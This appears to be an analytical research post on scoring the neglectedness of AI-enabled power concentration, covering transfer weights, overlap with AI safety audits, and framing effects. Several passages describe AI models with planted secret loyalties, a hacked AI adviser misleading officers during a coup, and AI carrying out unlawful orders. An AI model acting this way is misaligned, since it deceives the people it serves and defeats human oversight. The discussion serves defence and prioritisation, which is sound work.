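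Comparing a carefully chosen part of one problem with the whole of another is also misleading. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. The same objection applies to the narrow problem's 50-fold advantage, which is measured against the average dollar spent on the broad problem. Suppose another part of the broad problem, such as protecting journalists and human rights lawyers, had 20 units of scale and received $100 million a year. An extra dollar there would do 20 times as much good as the average dollar, so the narrow problem's advantage over that part would be only 2.5-fold.

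One way to check a new definition is to estimate the value of the same grant under the old and new definitions. A $500,000 grant to audit AI models buys the same audits whether the funder classifies it as work on AI-enabled power concentration, democracy or AI safety, so its estimated value should stay the same. If it changes, either one of the three factors still describes the old problem, or the new estimate is an average that includes work the grant wouldn't pay for.

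## Whether existing work on authoritarianism and inequality should count

With the illustrative budgets of $10 million and $10 billion, a transfer weight of about 5% for existing work is enough to cancel the narrow problem's advantage over the broad one. Nobody has measured the real weight, so people who argue about whether existing work should count are in effect guessing it, usually based on one of two arguments.

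### The crowding argument and the obsolescence argument

The crowding argument goes like this:

1. Many capable people already work to limit concentrated power.
2. Their work also protects against AI-enabled power concentration.
3. One more person adds little to a problem that already gets so much effort.

If all three premises are true, one more person working on AI-enabled power concentration adds little.

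People probably make the argument that existing work should count more often in conversation than in print, where it tends to appear as an objection for somebody to answer. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised it when she interviewed Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours in 2026. She pointed out that countries already have antitrust laws, that some tax the very rich, and that many people want less inequality and less misinformation, and she asked why we shouldn't expect all this to scale up, rather than divert specialists. She was testing Hadshar's view more than stating her own. The nearest thing to an endorsement is 80,000 Hours' concession about stable totalitarianism that one more person working on it matters much less if even a small fraction of military and diplomatic budgets pays for effective prevention.

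The obsolescence argument starts from why existing safeguards work:

1. They work because rulers need many people to cooperate.
2. AI may remove that need.
3. A safeguard fails when the thing it depends on disappears.

If so, existing work will do little about the AI case, and only the few dozen specialists should count.

*AI-enabled coups* states the first two premises. It argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and that advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. Longview Philanthropy calls this "coalition substitution". Qureshi quotes Hadshar's remark that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels" and may not carry over to AI. But none of them draws the conclusion. *AI-enabled coups* describes its remedies as "continuous with existing technical and governance practices",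 and Hadshar gives civilisation's long experience with checks and balances as a reason for hope.

Both conclusions depend on how much existing work helps once AI is powerful. The two sides would disagree about this even if they agreed about how many people work on concentrated power, about diminishing returns, and about what AI might do to a ruler's need for supporters.

The transfer weight depends on how well courts and trade unions would work "once AI is powerful", meaning when AI can do most jobs or is well on the way. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind. Courts and trade unions would go on working in that world, but the narrow problem would hardly arise there, so their success would be little evidence about the transfer weight.

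The obsolescence argument also slides from safeguards to the work behind them. If soldiers no longer matter, their refusal can't stop a coup, but a scholar who understands why their refusal used to matter may still have something useful to say about what should replace it. Selectorate theory, for example, explains how leaders behave by the number of supporters they need to stay in power. A leader who needs only a few can reward those few and neglect everyone else. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the theory to AI and predicts that political systems will favour smaller groups as AI reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs. The theory never assumed that rulers need many people. It treats the number as a variable, so it can handle the AI case without much alteration. (This is one forum post, so it shows that the theory can be applied to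 AI but not that political scientists are busy doing so.)

### How well each kind of work transfers

Coup researchers can learn from more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, by the count in *AI-enabled coups*. Naunihal Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which plotters can win by stopping everyone else from acting together. 80,000 Hours cites research by Erica De Bruin on how few troops this can take. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Singh's argument also applies well to coups that use AI. In a hypothetical scenario from *AI-enabled coups*, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers rely on, and it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh's argument suggests defending against this by giving officers an independent way to find out what their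 colleagues are doing.

AI would weaken the assumption that somebody in the army can hesitate, since robots that all obey the same commander don't need to coordinate. The evidence also comes from the wrong places. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and the countries with the most advanced AI include one very old democracy. Hadshar thinks a power grab might come at the end of a long, messy process and be carried out by a new kind of organisation made up of people and AI systems. Clever plans for protecting today's American government from a coup might then be irrelevant.

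Surveillance law transfers well where it limits what governments can collect or makes them disclose it. For example, Longview Philanthropy suggests making governments reveal what data they buy from commercial brokers, and this rule would work the same way whether a person or an AI system reads the data. But much of the protection people have today comes from a shortage of staff to do the analysis. Governments and businesses already collect data faster than they can analyse it, and *AI-enabled coups* points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. If an agency has 1,000 analysts who can each follow ten people closely, it can follow only 10,000 people, whatever the law allows. If AI does the analysis, the limit is the agency's computing budget, and a law that seemed tolerable when nobody could fully use it might allow the government to watch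 every judge and journalist in the country. Lawyers who drafted that law with human analysts in mind would need to revise it.

The principle in competition policy of not depending on a single supplier applies directly to AI-enabled power concentration. If several AI companies have similar capabilities, a government can use one company's systems to check another's. But if one company is far ahead, it may be the only organisation able to tell whether its own systems have secret loyalties. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent companies.

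Competition policy also depends on companies obeying the authorities, and on the authorities having time to act. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which a chief executive responds to a threatened break-up by ordering his robots to build an army of tiny drones. A less extreme worry is that a company could automate its own research and pull far ahead within months, without buying a rival or doing anything else that would normally trigger a review.

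A competitive market also does little to stop a head of state from concentrating power. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a president could get AI systems made personally loyal to him even if many evenly matched companies were selling to the government. In her account, this happens partly because the companies fail to coordinate to refuse him. Competition law generally discourages agreements between rivals, so strict enforcement could conceivably make a joint refusal harder.

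For redistribution, the most useful research may be on countries that rely on oil revenue. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway isn't, and Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours two possible explanations. Perhaps Norway was safe because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived. If so, people who strengthen institutions today are also protecting against AI-enabled power concentration. Or perhaps Norway simply depends less on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, in one way or another. Every country would then depend on AI far more than Norway depends on oil, so Norway's experience would no longer be reassuring.

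Most plans for redistribution assume that the recipients have some power over the government that pays them. Hadshar expects governments to try to share the gains from AI, but she worries that people who live on state payments and have no jobs can't strike if the payments stop or come with conditions. Qureshi's interview for 80,000 Hours includes the good objection that retired and unemployed people can vote even though they don't produce anything. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and that AI could change what people believe about who deserves a vote. I would add that retired people have so far lived alongside many more workers whose cooperation governments still needed, so we can't infer much from their example about a country where nobody works.

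Whistleblower protection probably transfers best in the short run. Secure ways to report wrongdoing, and laws against retaliation, can protect an engineer who discovers a secret loyalty in much the same way as they protect an accountant who discovers fraud. But these protections only work if there are employees to notice the wrongdoing, and a chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems has nobody left to report him. *AI-enabled coups* proposes that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, and Longview Philanthropy wants to fund ways for government AI to report illegal requests. Employment lawyers could help decide who should receive such reports, but protection from dismissal is irrelevant to software, and a system trained to be loyal to its boss wouldn't make the report.

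All of these safeguards get weaker as AI replaces people, so the transfer weight depends on when the danger arrives. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual speed, though she doesn't find that speed very plausible. Someone who expects power to concentrate over decades, while most officials are still human, should give existing work a fairly high weight, but a low one if they expect one company to pull ahead in a year. The same person might reasonably use both weights, since a president might attempt a coup with a partly automated army long before anyone could run an economy without workers.

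### The overlap with AI safety

Both arguments concern people who work on democracy, law and inequality. They tend to leave out people who work on AI safety, whose work may transfer better.

AI safety researchers developed alignment audits, which check whether a model has hidden objectives, mainly because a model might acquire bad goals by accident and conceal them. But these audits may also find hidden goals that an executive put there. Similarly, information security controls that stop an AI system from altering its successor's training can also stop a person from doing so. The post that announced *AI-enabled coups* acknowledges "a lot of overlap" between the measures that help against coups and those that help against AI takeover, and also mentions transparency about what AI systems can do and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. The same post calls coups "much more neglected" than AI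 takeover. Both statements can be true, but the more the measures overlap, the smaller the difference in neglect.

Suppose that a tenth of the roughly 600 technical researchers in AI safety work on audits, monitoring and security, and that half of what they do also guards against human tampering, which is equivalent to 30 full-time staff. If another 20 full-time staff work directly on AI-enabled power concentration, the effective total is 50, and AI safety's lead in technical staff falls from 30 to one to 12 to one. Hadshar suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI-enabled power concentration is so neglected that it could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still be competitive. With these invented numbers, it would have to be a fortieth as important.

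A sceptic could fairly ask why 80,000 Hours doesn't include these 30 people. It usually answers that indirect help belongs in the solvability score. However, its profile lists audits and security under solvability as reasons for optimism, because they seem quite tractable. They may well be, but if AI safety researchers will do much of this work anyway, each newcomer to the field adds less to the solution, so the prospect of the researchers' help should lower the score.

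The biggest reason not to give AI safety work full credit is that ordinary security protects a company from outsiders and junior staff, while the most dangerous person here may be the chief executive, who can demand access to anything. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends measures that would bind even senior insiders. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and companies would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places to make any later changes detectable. The report also recommends letting auditors see the training code and its full history, since planting a secret loyalty in a model may require unusual steps that would be visible there. A company that cared only about accidents and foreign spies might not take all these measures.

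Some work on AI safety could make a coup easier. Methods for making AI reliably pursue a chosen goal can also be used to make it reliably serve one person. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI to seize it if they fear that it will turn on them. Research that removed this fear would remove a deterrent. Audits could also make some coups easier. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours the example of a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to switch off its systems if the government uses them to seize power. An audit that exposed this would make a company coup less likely but a government coup more likely. 80,000 Hours also concedes that tighter security slows the spread of AI capabilities, which concentrates power somewhat, though it expects the overall effect to be good.

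These doubts justify a weight below 100%, but not the zero weight implied by a headcount of a few dozen. It would be inconsistent to credit election monitors with some protection against AI-enabled coups while giving no credit to someone who searches AI models for hidden goals.

### The evidence so far

80,000 Hours' profile suggests ten things people could do now to reduce the risk. In the table, I sort them by whether the work would exist without AI, and name the existing field that seems closest. A few rows could be sorted either way.

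| Intervention suggested by 80,000 Hours | AI-specific or general? | Closest existing field |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law | AI-specific | AI safety and legal theory |
| Test whether the rules for a model's behaviour would let it help with a power grab | AI-specific | AI safety |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | AI-specific | AI safety |
| Improve security inside AI companies | General, adapted to AI | Information security |
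| Write contracts that stop either AI companies or governments from gaining too much influence | General, adapted to AI | Public procurement |
| Share access to the best AI | AI-specific | AI governance |
| Build data centres in democracies outside the United States | AI-specific | Industrial policy |
| Require openness about what AI can do and who uses it | General, adapted to AI | Company disclosure rules |
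| Strengthen protection for whistleblowers | General | Employment law |
| Build AI tools that help people reason and coordinate | AI-specific | Software and journalism |

Six of the ten items on 80,000 Hours' list are AI-specific, and only whistleblower protection would look much the same if AI didn't exist. The list doesn't include antitrust cases, wealth taxes or election monitoring. This is limited evidence that existing work transfers poorly, because 80,000 Hours was listing things that still need doing and may have left out useful work that people already do.

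Hadshar answers the crowding argument more directly. She told 80,000 Hours that existing work on concentrated power is relevant and helpful, but that some of the necessary measures restrict AI systems themselves, and antitrust law and ordinary investigative journalism won't produce those. She doesn't expect law-following AI or audits for secret loyalties unless somebody deliberately works on them. She thinks plenty of people already pay attention to other measures, such as rules on how governments use AI, but they mostly focus on particular uses and rarely on the most extreme risks. These are one researcher's forecasts, and her field would benefit if people believed them, but they are specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike most claims about whether existing work transfers.

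Law-following AI also shows how hard it is to separate AI-specific work from general work. Courts and legal scholars have spent centuries working out what to do when the law is unclear, and engineers who want AI to obey the law need their help. But the law depends on human judgment in ways lawyers rarely have to state. *AI-enabled coups* considers training AI systems to accept a committee's interpretation of the rules, much as people accept a supreme court's. People accept its rulings only up to a point. If the court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would probably ignore it. If AI systems always deferred to the court, this limit would disappear and the judges could stage a coup. Legal expertise is necessary, but someone also has to identify which parts of the law depend on people being able to refuse.

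Longview Philanthropy's willingness to pay for general defences is probably the clearest sign from a funder that existing work should count at least partly. But Longview also warned applicants that AI may soon put such defences under extraordinary pressure, and it wants each applicant to show a link to the AI-driven risk. It therefore doesn't seem to expect all work on checks and balances to help equally.

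There are few signs that established institutes have taken up the AI problem. AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, explains its position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making human-level AI the sole focus, and its own work deals with challenges that "manifest in the present or the near future". This is one organisation explaining its priorities, but it has considered the question and decided to keep its agenda mostly as it was.

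80,000 Hours names six organisations that have researched or taken an interest in AI-enabled power concentration. Two of them, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, are AI safety groups. The others are Forethought, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. None of the six is an established democracy, competition policy or anti-corruption organisation. The list may partly reflect whom 80,000 Hours knows, but it fits the view that AI safety is the closest existing field.

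Individual scholars have been easier to involve. *AI-enabled coups* thanks De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman for comments, and it cites research by all three on coups or democratic backsliding. They didn't have to change careers to help. If a few hours of their time improved the report, some of the existing field's knowledge can transfer with very little effort, even though the field as a whole hasn't focused on AI.

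Work can help prevent AI-enabled power concentration even if the people doing it aren't thinking about that risk. If a watchdog that cares only about present harms persuades a government to restrict police use of face recognition, the restriction also hinders a future dictator. So established institutes' reluctance to work on advanced AI is good evidence that they won't invent AI-specific safeguards, but weak evidence about whether their ordinary work helps.

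Where the money is spent may matter more than what the people spending it have in mind. *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world. It identifies that country as the United States, and possibly China in future. Most official aid for government and civil society goes to countries nowhere near that frontier. Even an excellent election monitor in Malawi may have almost no influence over who controls the most advanced AI. Aid makes up most of the money in the widest count of the broad problem, so the average weight for that count is probably very low, even if the weight for American courts, whistleblower lawyers and surveillance law is substantial.

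### What would show that transfer is high or low

The overlap with AI safety is the easiest part to test. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI companies appoint a team to try to plant a secret loyalty in a model under realistic conditions. A company could run this exercise against the audits and security it already has for ordinary safety reasons, and give some team members a senior executive's level of access. If the existing defences caught most attempts, AI safety work would deserve a high weight. If they caught outsiders but missed team members with executive access, the weight should be much lower, and specialists in power concentration would need to develop the missing defences.

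A similar exercise could test laws and institutions. Retired officers, judges and civil servants could play through an attempted coup under current rules, first with people in every post and then with AI systems in more and more of them. The organisers would record which safeguards still stopped the attempt. Existing work would transfer well if most safeguards survived until nearly every post was automated, and badly if replacing a single office was enough to defeat them. The players would be guessing how future AI behaves, so the result would be suggestive at best, but it would identify which safeguards depend on which people.

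Real events will provide better evidence. One sign of high transfer would be a court using an existing surveillance law, without amendment, to stop a government from using AI to analyse data it had bought. Another would be an AI company employee who exposed a serious abuse and kept her job because of a law written for banks or hospitals. Signs of low transfer would include an agency staying within the law while watching far more people than the legislature had imagined, or an AI system carrying out an unlawful order that human officials had refused.

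Longview's grants could also help show how much existing work should count. If organisations that already work on courts, surveillance or corruption win funding and produce useful safeguards within a few months, the main shortage was probably attention, and their existing staff should count for a good deal. Those staff should count for much less if the organisations have to hire new people and start from scratch.

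## Whether neglectedness can be judged at the level of whole problems

Anyone arguing about the right transfer weight assumes that a problem has a definite size and budget. Some critics, many of them in the effective altruism movement, doubt that anyone can usefully score whole problems, whether or not the score includes courts and trade unions.

### Choosing the best-looking part

80,000 Hours concedes part of the critics' case by warning that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score higher than broad ones, such as global health. Improving health in Kenya likewise looks more impressive than improving health in Costa Rica, and 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with either result.

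The findings are legitimate because some parts of a problem really are better opportunities than others. Kenya, for example, is poorer than Costa Rica and has more untreated disease that is cheap to treat. Someone who narrows "global health" to "malaria" and then pays for mosquito nets has found a better use for the money. Similarly, if work on AI-enabled power concentration does more good per dollar than other work on authoritarianism and inequality, donors should want to know.

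Comparing the best part of one problem with the whole of another is unfair. There is also a risk that someone raises money by citing malaria's score, then spends it on hospitals in general. An organisation would do the same if it told donors that only a few dozen people work on AI-enabled power concentration, then spent their money on voter registration.

People can also mislead themselves by accident, because the more finely they divide a problem, the more random error inflates the highest score. Suppose someone divides a problem into ten equally good parts and scores each one, with random errors whose standard deviation is two points, or a factor of ten. On average, the highest score will be about three points too high, so that part will look about 35 times better than it is. With a hundred parts, the highest score will be about five points too high, a factor of more than 300.

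In the illustrative comparison, the narrow problem scored 3.4 points higher than the broad one, so errors of this size could account for most of its lead. But nobody identified AI-enabled power concentration by scoring ten parts of a bigger problem and keeping the best. The estimate of how many people work on it is also probably right to within a factor of a few, so most of the error is in the estimates of scale and solvability.

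When 80,000 Hours assesses an intervention, it starts by assuming the intervention isn't very effective and revises this only as far as the evidence justifies. We could treat the narrow problem's lead the same way. If real differences between parts are typically about as large as the errors in scoring them, we should roughly halve the lead, to 1.7 points. The narrow problem would then be about seven times as good as the broad one, rather than 50 times.

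### The terms that cancel

A more radical objection is that neglectedness has no place in the formula. The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, so their values make no difference to the good done per extra dollar. Lamp posts would cancel in the same way if we multiplied the good done per lamp post in Oxford by the number of lamp posts per dollar, and nobody would conclude from this that lamp posts matter.

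But a motorist can work out what a mile costs her by multiplying the price of a litre of petrol by the litres her car uses per mile. The litres cancel, but they are still useful because she can easily find both numbers and couldn't look up the cost per mile directly. Lamp posts are useless because we have no idea how much good there is per lamp post.

80,000 Hours says it splits the good done per extra dollar into three terms because the whole is hard to estimate directly, while people can estimate the parts separately. If someone claimed that $1,000 would solve a millionth of the problem of AI-enabled power concentration, most of us couldn't say whether that figure was sensible or a thousand times too high. We would be somewhat better at judging how bad the outcome would be and what a field twice as large could achieve. The third term, current spending, is mostly a matter of fact. Separate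 terms also help people find out where they disagree.

The objection is right that definitions can't change what a dollar achieves, just as switching from litres to gallons can't change what the motorist pays per mile. But a funder, unlike the motorist, is working from guesses, and a definition can mislead only by affecting those guesses. For example, if a funder assumes that doubling the effort solves about 10% of any problem, however people define it, moving the problem's boundary will change the funder's estimate of what a dollar achieves.

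Critics also dislike the percentage increase because it mixes what a newcomer gives with what others have already given. The same donation is a smaller percentage of a larger budget, but it achieves less there only if returns diminish. The critics think we should check whether they do in each field rather than assume it.

A crowded field is worth checking for good opportunities, because people often choose projects for reasons other than how much good they would do. One critic found that only four of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, which many effective altruists consider the most important animal welfare problem. If funders of democracy choose projects just as haphazardly, excellent opportunities may remain in a field that receives $10 billion a year. This possibility weakens the crowding argument, since many people could be working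 on concentrated power while the most useful projects remain undone. It also weakens the case for the narrow problem, because a small field has less of an advantage if large fields still have good opportunities.

Work on some problems also produces most of its value at the end. A nearly finished vaccine protects nobody, so the early researchers may contribute as much as the later ones even though only the later ones see results. Protection against an AI-enabled coup might be partly like this. A head of state who can't plant a secret loyalty in a military AI system may order it to obey him instead, so audits for secret loyalties might achieve little until someone also limits who can give the system orders. 80,000 Hours handles such cases with expected values, scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as certainly solving 10% of it. This credits early work, but it doesn't show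 whether the thousandth person to work on a problem would raise the chance of success by less than the tenth.

### Nobody funds a problem

Some critics would estimate the value of particular interventions instead of assessing whole problems, because donors pay for specific things such as mosquito nets, draft laws and audits, not for "malaria" or "democracy" as such.

The economist Lant Pritchett compared research on economic growth with an anti-poverty programme without needing to know the total scale of poverty or how neglected growth research was. The programme produced about $1.72 in benefits for each dollar spent. He put the cost of employing every economist in the world for 50 years at about $300 billion, and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If all those economists did nothing except raise the chance of that change by four percentage points,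 the expected benefit was $560 billion, more than the programme would have produced with the same money.

However, Pritchett's comparison gives the value of the *average* economist. A donor deciding whether to pay for one more also needs to know how much work the existing economists have left undone, which is a question of neglectedness. Pritchett could also measure China's growth. No country has yet prevented an AI-enabled seizure of power, so a similar estimate for the narrow problem would have to start from an invented probability.

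A subtler version of the objection is that scoring a problem already means scoring its solutions, because estimating solvability requires some idea of what people would do with the money. On this view, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best known ways to reduce poverty do more good per dollar than the best known ways to slow climate change. Similarly, "AI-enabled power concentration is a priority" would mean that the best option for addressing it, perhaps audits for secret loyalties, does more good per dollar than the best alternatives elsewhere. The number of other people working on the problem would matter only if it affected what that option achieved.

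This seems right about what the claims mean, but we still need a way to decide which interventions to investigate. Sometimes we can dismiss a whole problem because nothing would work, because other people will solve it anyway, or because it is too small to matter. Each reason uses one of the three factors, and none requires studying particular projects in detail.

The narrow problem passes this rough screen unless someone is confident that nothing people do now could affect who controls advanced AI, or that companies and governments will build the necessary safeguards without outside help. The broad problem also passes, since few people expect governments to solve authoritarianism soon. The screen can therefore show that both problems deserve a closer look, but not that one is 50 times better to work on than the other.

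Screening can also go wrong when the categories are too broad. A donor who rejects "work on concentrated power" as crowded may never learn about audits for secret loyalties. One who accepts only the narrow problem may never consider a lawsuit over police surveillance that would do more good. In either case, the donor is less likely to look again after ruling out a category, so a quick misjudgment could last for years.

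People who plan further ahead have a better reason to think in terms of problems. A student who wants to be useful in ten years can choose a group of related interventions that require similar knowledge and contacts, and decide between them later. She can't base her choice of degree on the best auditing method of 2026, because that method will probably be obsolete in ten years.

### Counting neglect more than once

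Even someone who accepts the three factors can count a problem's neglectedness several times. An assessor might give the problem a high score for neglectedness, then raise its score for scale because nobody has reduced the danger yet, and its score for solvability because nobody has tried the obvious solutions. Most of the case for the problem would then come from the single fact that it is neglected.

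The extra credit can determine which problem ranks higher. Suppose an assessor gives the narrow problem 8 for neglectedness, then adds two points each to its scale and solvability scores because so few people work on it. Those four extra points make the problem look 100 times more promising.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting, and offers its quantitative definitions as a remedy. These definitions work best for solvability. If promising ideas take few resources to try because nobody has tried them, that advantage is already counted under neglectedness, since doubling a small field takes few resources. Solvability should then measure only what the doubling would achieve. Another remedy is to score each factor while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how solvable the problem is compared with others that are equally neglected.

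Adding points to scale can be correct. If people have already removed half of a danger, solving what remains does half as much good as solving an untouched danger of the same original size. But it is a mistake to score one problem by what remains and the other by how bad things would be if nobody had ever worked on it. For example, courts and elections already prevent many seizures of power, so anyone who scores the narrow problem as if nobody had tried to prevent it should do the same for the broad one.

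Critics of the narrow problem can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who rates the broad problem lower because it is crowded, and lower again because thousands of people have worked on it without success, may be counting the number of people twice. Lack of success is evidence about solvability only if progress has been worse than we would expect from ordinary diminishing returns.

### How grouping affects people's judgments

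Definitions mislead by affecting people's guesses, so it matters whether those guesses change when the categories do. Psychologists have found that people often divide money differently when the same options are grouped differently, an effect called partition dependence.

In one study in Fox, Ratner and Lieb's *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (2005), people divided a hypothetical donation among one international and four local charity funds. When the five funds appeared as separate options, the international fund received 21% on average, close to an equal fifth. When the same five funds appeared with the local ones grouped under a "local" heading, the international fund received 55%, close to an equal half.

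In another of their studies, graduate students advised on how to divide a university's financial aid among six ranges of family income. Students who saw five ranges up to $75,000 and one above it gave 95.9% of the money to families on $75,000 or less. Students who saw one range up to $75,000 and five above it gave those families 47.7%. An equal split among the six ranges would have given those families 83% and 17% respectively. Both groups therefore favoured poorer families, but the choice of ranges changed those families' share by 48 percentage points.

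Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated this study with 121 people at Wesleyan University, an American liberal arts college. Wesleyan had dropped its policy of admitting students without regard to their ability to pay, which led to demonstrations, and more than half of the participants received financial aid. The researchers thought that people with strong views might be less affected by the ranges, but the figures were almost the same, at 94.7% and 49.4%. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of ranges side by side, and the last digit of their student number determined which set they used. This made it obvious that the ranges were arbitrary, but the figures were still 93.0% and 51.7%.

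The effect doesn't appear in every task. Fox and colleagues reported that people's choice of sweets depended on how the experimenters arranged them in bowls, but Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in three experiments with 300 people. When 80 adults shared out 12 food tokens among zoo animals, the grouping of the animals made no difference either.

Probability estimates can also depend on how the possibilities are grouped. According to FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Ding and Feldman (2025) mostly reproduced an earlier finding of this effect, though with weaker effects. This matters for scale, which depends partly on how likely each route to power concentration is. If a list separates power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, readers may give each about a third of the total risk.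 If it combines the last two, they may give power grabs closer to half.

The effect may be weaker in professional funders, who know more than students and presumably have firmer preferences, because Fox and colleagues found weaker effects in people with relevant experience or stronger preferences. But experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *CORPORATE CAPITAL ALLOCATION*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) found that companies tended to spread investment too evenly across their business units. Experienced managers who divided money within an imaginary company, where they had no private interest in any division, also gave different answers depending on how its divisions and subdivisions were organised. Xing and colleagues also describe a study in which primary care providers chose aggressive treatments less often when those treatments were grouped than when they were listed individually.

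Setting a foundation's programme budget is fairly similar to these tasks. The directors might divide money between "democracy" and "AI" and consider AI-enabled power concentration a small part of each. The problem might receive much more money as a third programme, even if the directors had learned nothing new about it. Separate listings, such as the one 80,000 Hours gives it, could make the problem less neglected over time. This effect gives donors who think the problem receives too little a reason to list it separately, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

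How a problem is defined matters less to grantmakers who judge applications one at a time. Longview Philanthropy named twelve priority areas, but it can give most of its money to two of them if the best applications are in those two. The definitions would affect its grants more if its staff felt that every area should receive something.

People may also judge whether a problem is neglected by comparing its share of the money with an equal share. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* reports a study of 391 people whose judgments of a country's inequality depended on how the researchers divided its population into groups. The proposed explanation is that people compare the distribution they see with an equal split between the groups and don't allow enough for differences in group size. If people judge charitable spending in a similar way,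 a chart that gives the narrow problem its own bar will make it look underfunded, even to readers who think it is only a thousandth of the broad problem. Nobody seems to have tested this on neglectedness. Researchers could do so by asking some grantmakers to score the broad problem as a whole and others to score ten parts of it, then checking whether the two sets of scores imply the same value for an extra dollar.

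### Drawing the boundary to suit a decision

Choosing categories to suit the decision can make their boundaries less arbitrary. A foundation hiring a specialist grantmaker needs a category that one person can learn well. AI-enabled power concentration seems about the right size, since one grantmaker could get to know a few dozen researchers and their organisations. A government setting its aid budget needs a category closer to the broad problem. Someone choosing between two grant applications can compare them directly.

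The narrow problem is a worse category for choosing a career. An engineer who audits models for secret loyalties could easily move into other AI safety work, but not into designing tax systems, even ones meant to stop a few people from gaining control through AI. Her skills determine her realistic alternatives, which include work outside the narrow problem and exclude some work within it.

How well someone suits the work can also matter more than how few people do it. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. An outstanding election lawyer who became a mediocre model auditor could therefore lose most or all of the 50-fold advantage in the illustrative comparison.

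Whether to count people or money also depends on the decision. 80,000 Hours suggests using whichever measure gives the lower neglectedness score, but money can't always replace people. An alternative is to define effective effort as the square root of the product of money and people. If progress grows with the logarithm of this effort, then progress equals half the logarithm of money plus half the logarithm of people, apart from a constant. So the value of one more person depends only on how many people there already are, and the value of one more dollar depends only on how much money there already is.

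Under this formula, donors should look at the budget and job seekers at the headcount. Suppose Longview's grants add $24 million a year to the narrow problem before anyone new joins the field. The budget would rise from at most $10 million to as much as $34 million, and a donor would score the problem at about 7. A job seeker would still see a few dozen people working on it and would score it at about 9. Both scores could be right because they measure different resources.

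This approach doesn't stop people from choosing a category that favours their own project. A fundraiser can still describe the donor's decision as one between AI-enabled power concentration and "democracy in general". The donor can guard against this by insisting that the fundraiser search just as carefully for the most promising problem within democracy, so that the donor compares one narrow problem with another.

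### Drawing the boundary by what can substitute for what

Competition lawyers have a similar difficulty, because a company can look dominant or ordinary depending on how they define its market. In 1956 the United States Supreme Court considered whether the chemical company du Pont had a monopoly. Du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the country, but cellophane accounted for less than 20% of flexible packaging. The court decided the relevant market was flexible packaging and ruled in du Pont's favor.

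Competition authorities now often ask whether a company that controlled every supplier of a product could profitably raise the price by 5% or 10%. If too many customers would switch to another product, the authority counts that product as part of the same market and repeats the test. Funders could similarly ask whether, if one kind of work shrank by a tenth, a modest increase in another kind could make up for the loss. If so, the two belong to the same problem, and effort on one makes the other less neglected.

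The table applies this question to five kinds of work on the narrow problem and, for each kind, lists other work that would make it more useful without replacing it. All the entries are judgments.

| Work on the narrow problem | Closest substitute | Work that makes it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing models for secret loyalties | Audits for goals a model acquired by accident | Courts that punish whoever planted the loyalty |
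| Limiting AI surveillance by the state | Ordinary surveillance law | Journalists who expose violations |
| Protecting whistleblowers at AI companies | General employment law | Regulators who act on the reports |
| Training AI to follow the law | Very little at present | Legal research on unclear cases |
| Preserving people's economic leverage | Research on tax, labour and oil-funded governments | Elections that governments still respect |

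Neither the narrow nor the broad problem passes this test as a single unit. Audits for secret loyalties belong with AI safety, since more of one kind of audit could make up for a cut in the other. Work on economic leverage belongs in a different category from these audits, even though most definitions of the narrow problem could include both. Very little spending on democracy abroad would be in the same category as any of the five.

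The last column matters because a single transfer weight counts all related work as a substitute. If courts become more independent, people who plant secret loyalties are more likely to be punished when an audit finds them, so the audit does more good. Spending on courts would then raise the value of the next auditor, and counting it as crowding would get the direction of the effect wrong. But independent courts might also stop some seizures of power without any audits, leaving less for the auditor to prevent, so the overall effect could go either way.

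The question is harder to answer for safeguards than for packaging, because authorities can observe what customers buy when prices change, but nobody can observe how the risk of a coup changes when a foundation stops paying for audits. The cellophane case also involved a known error. If du Pont had already raised its price as far as it could, customers would have considered alternatives they would have ignored at a lower price, so poor substitutes would have looked like good ones. Similarly, people may treat courts as the alternative to audits because there are hardly any audits, even though courts would be a poor replacement for a proper auditing programme.

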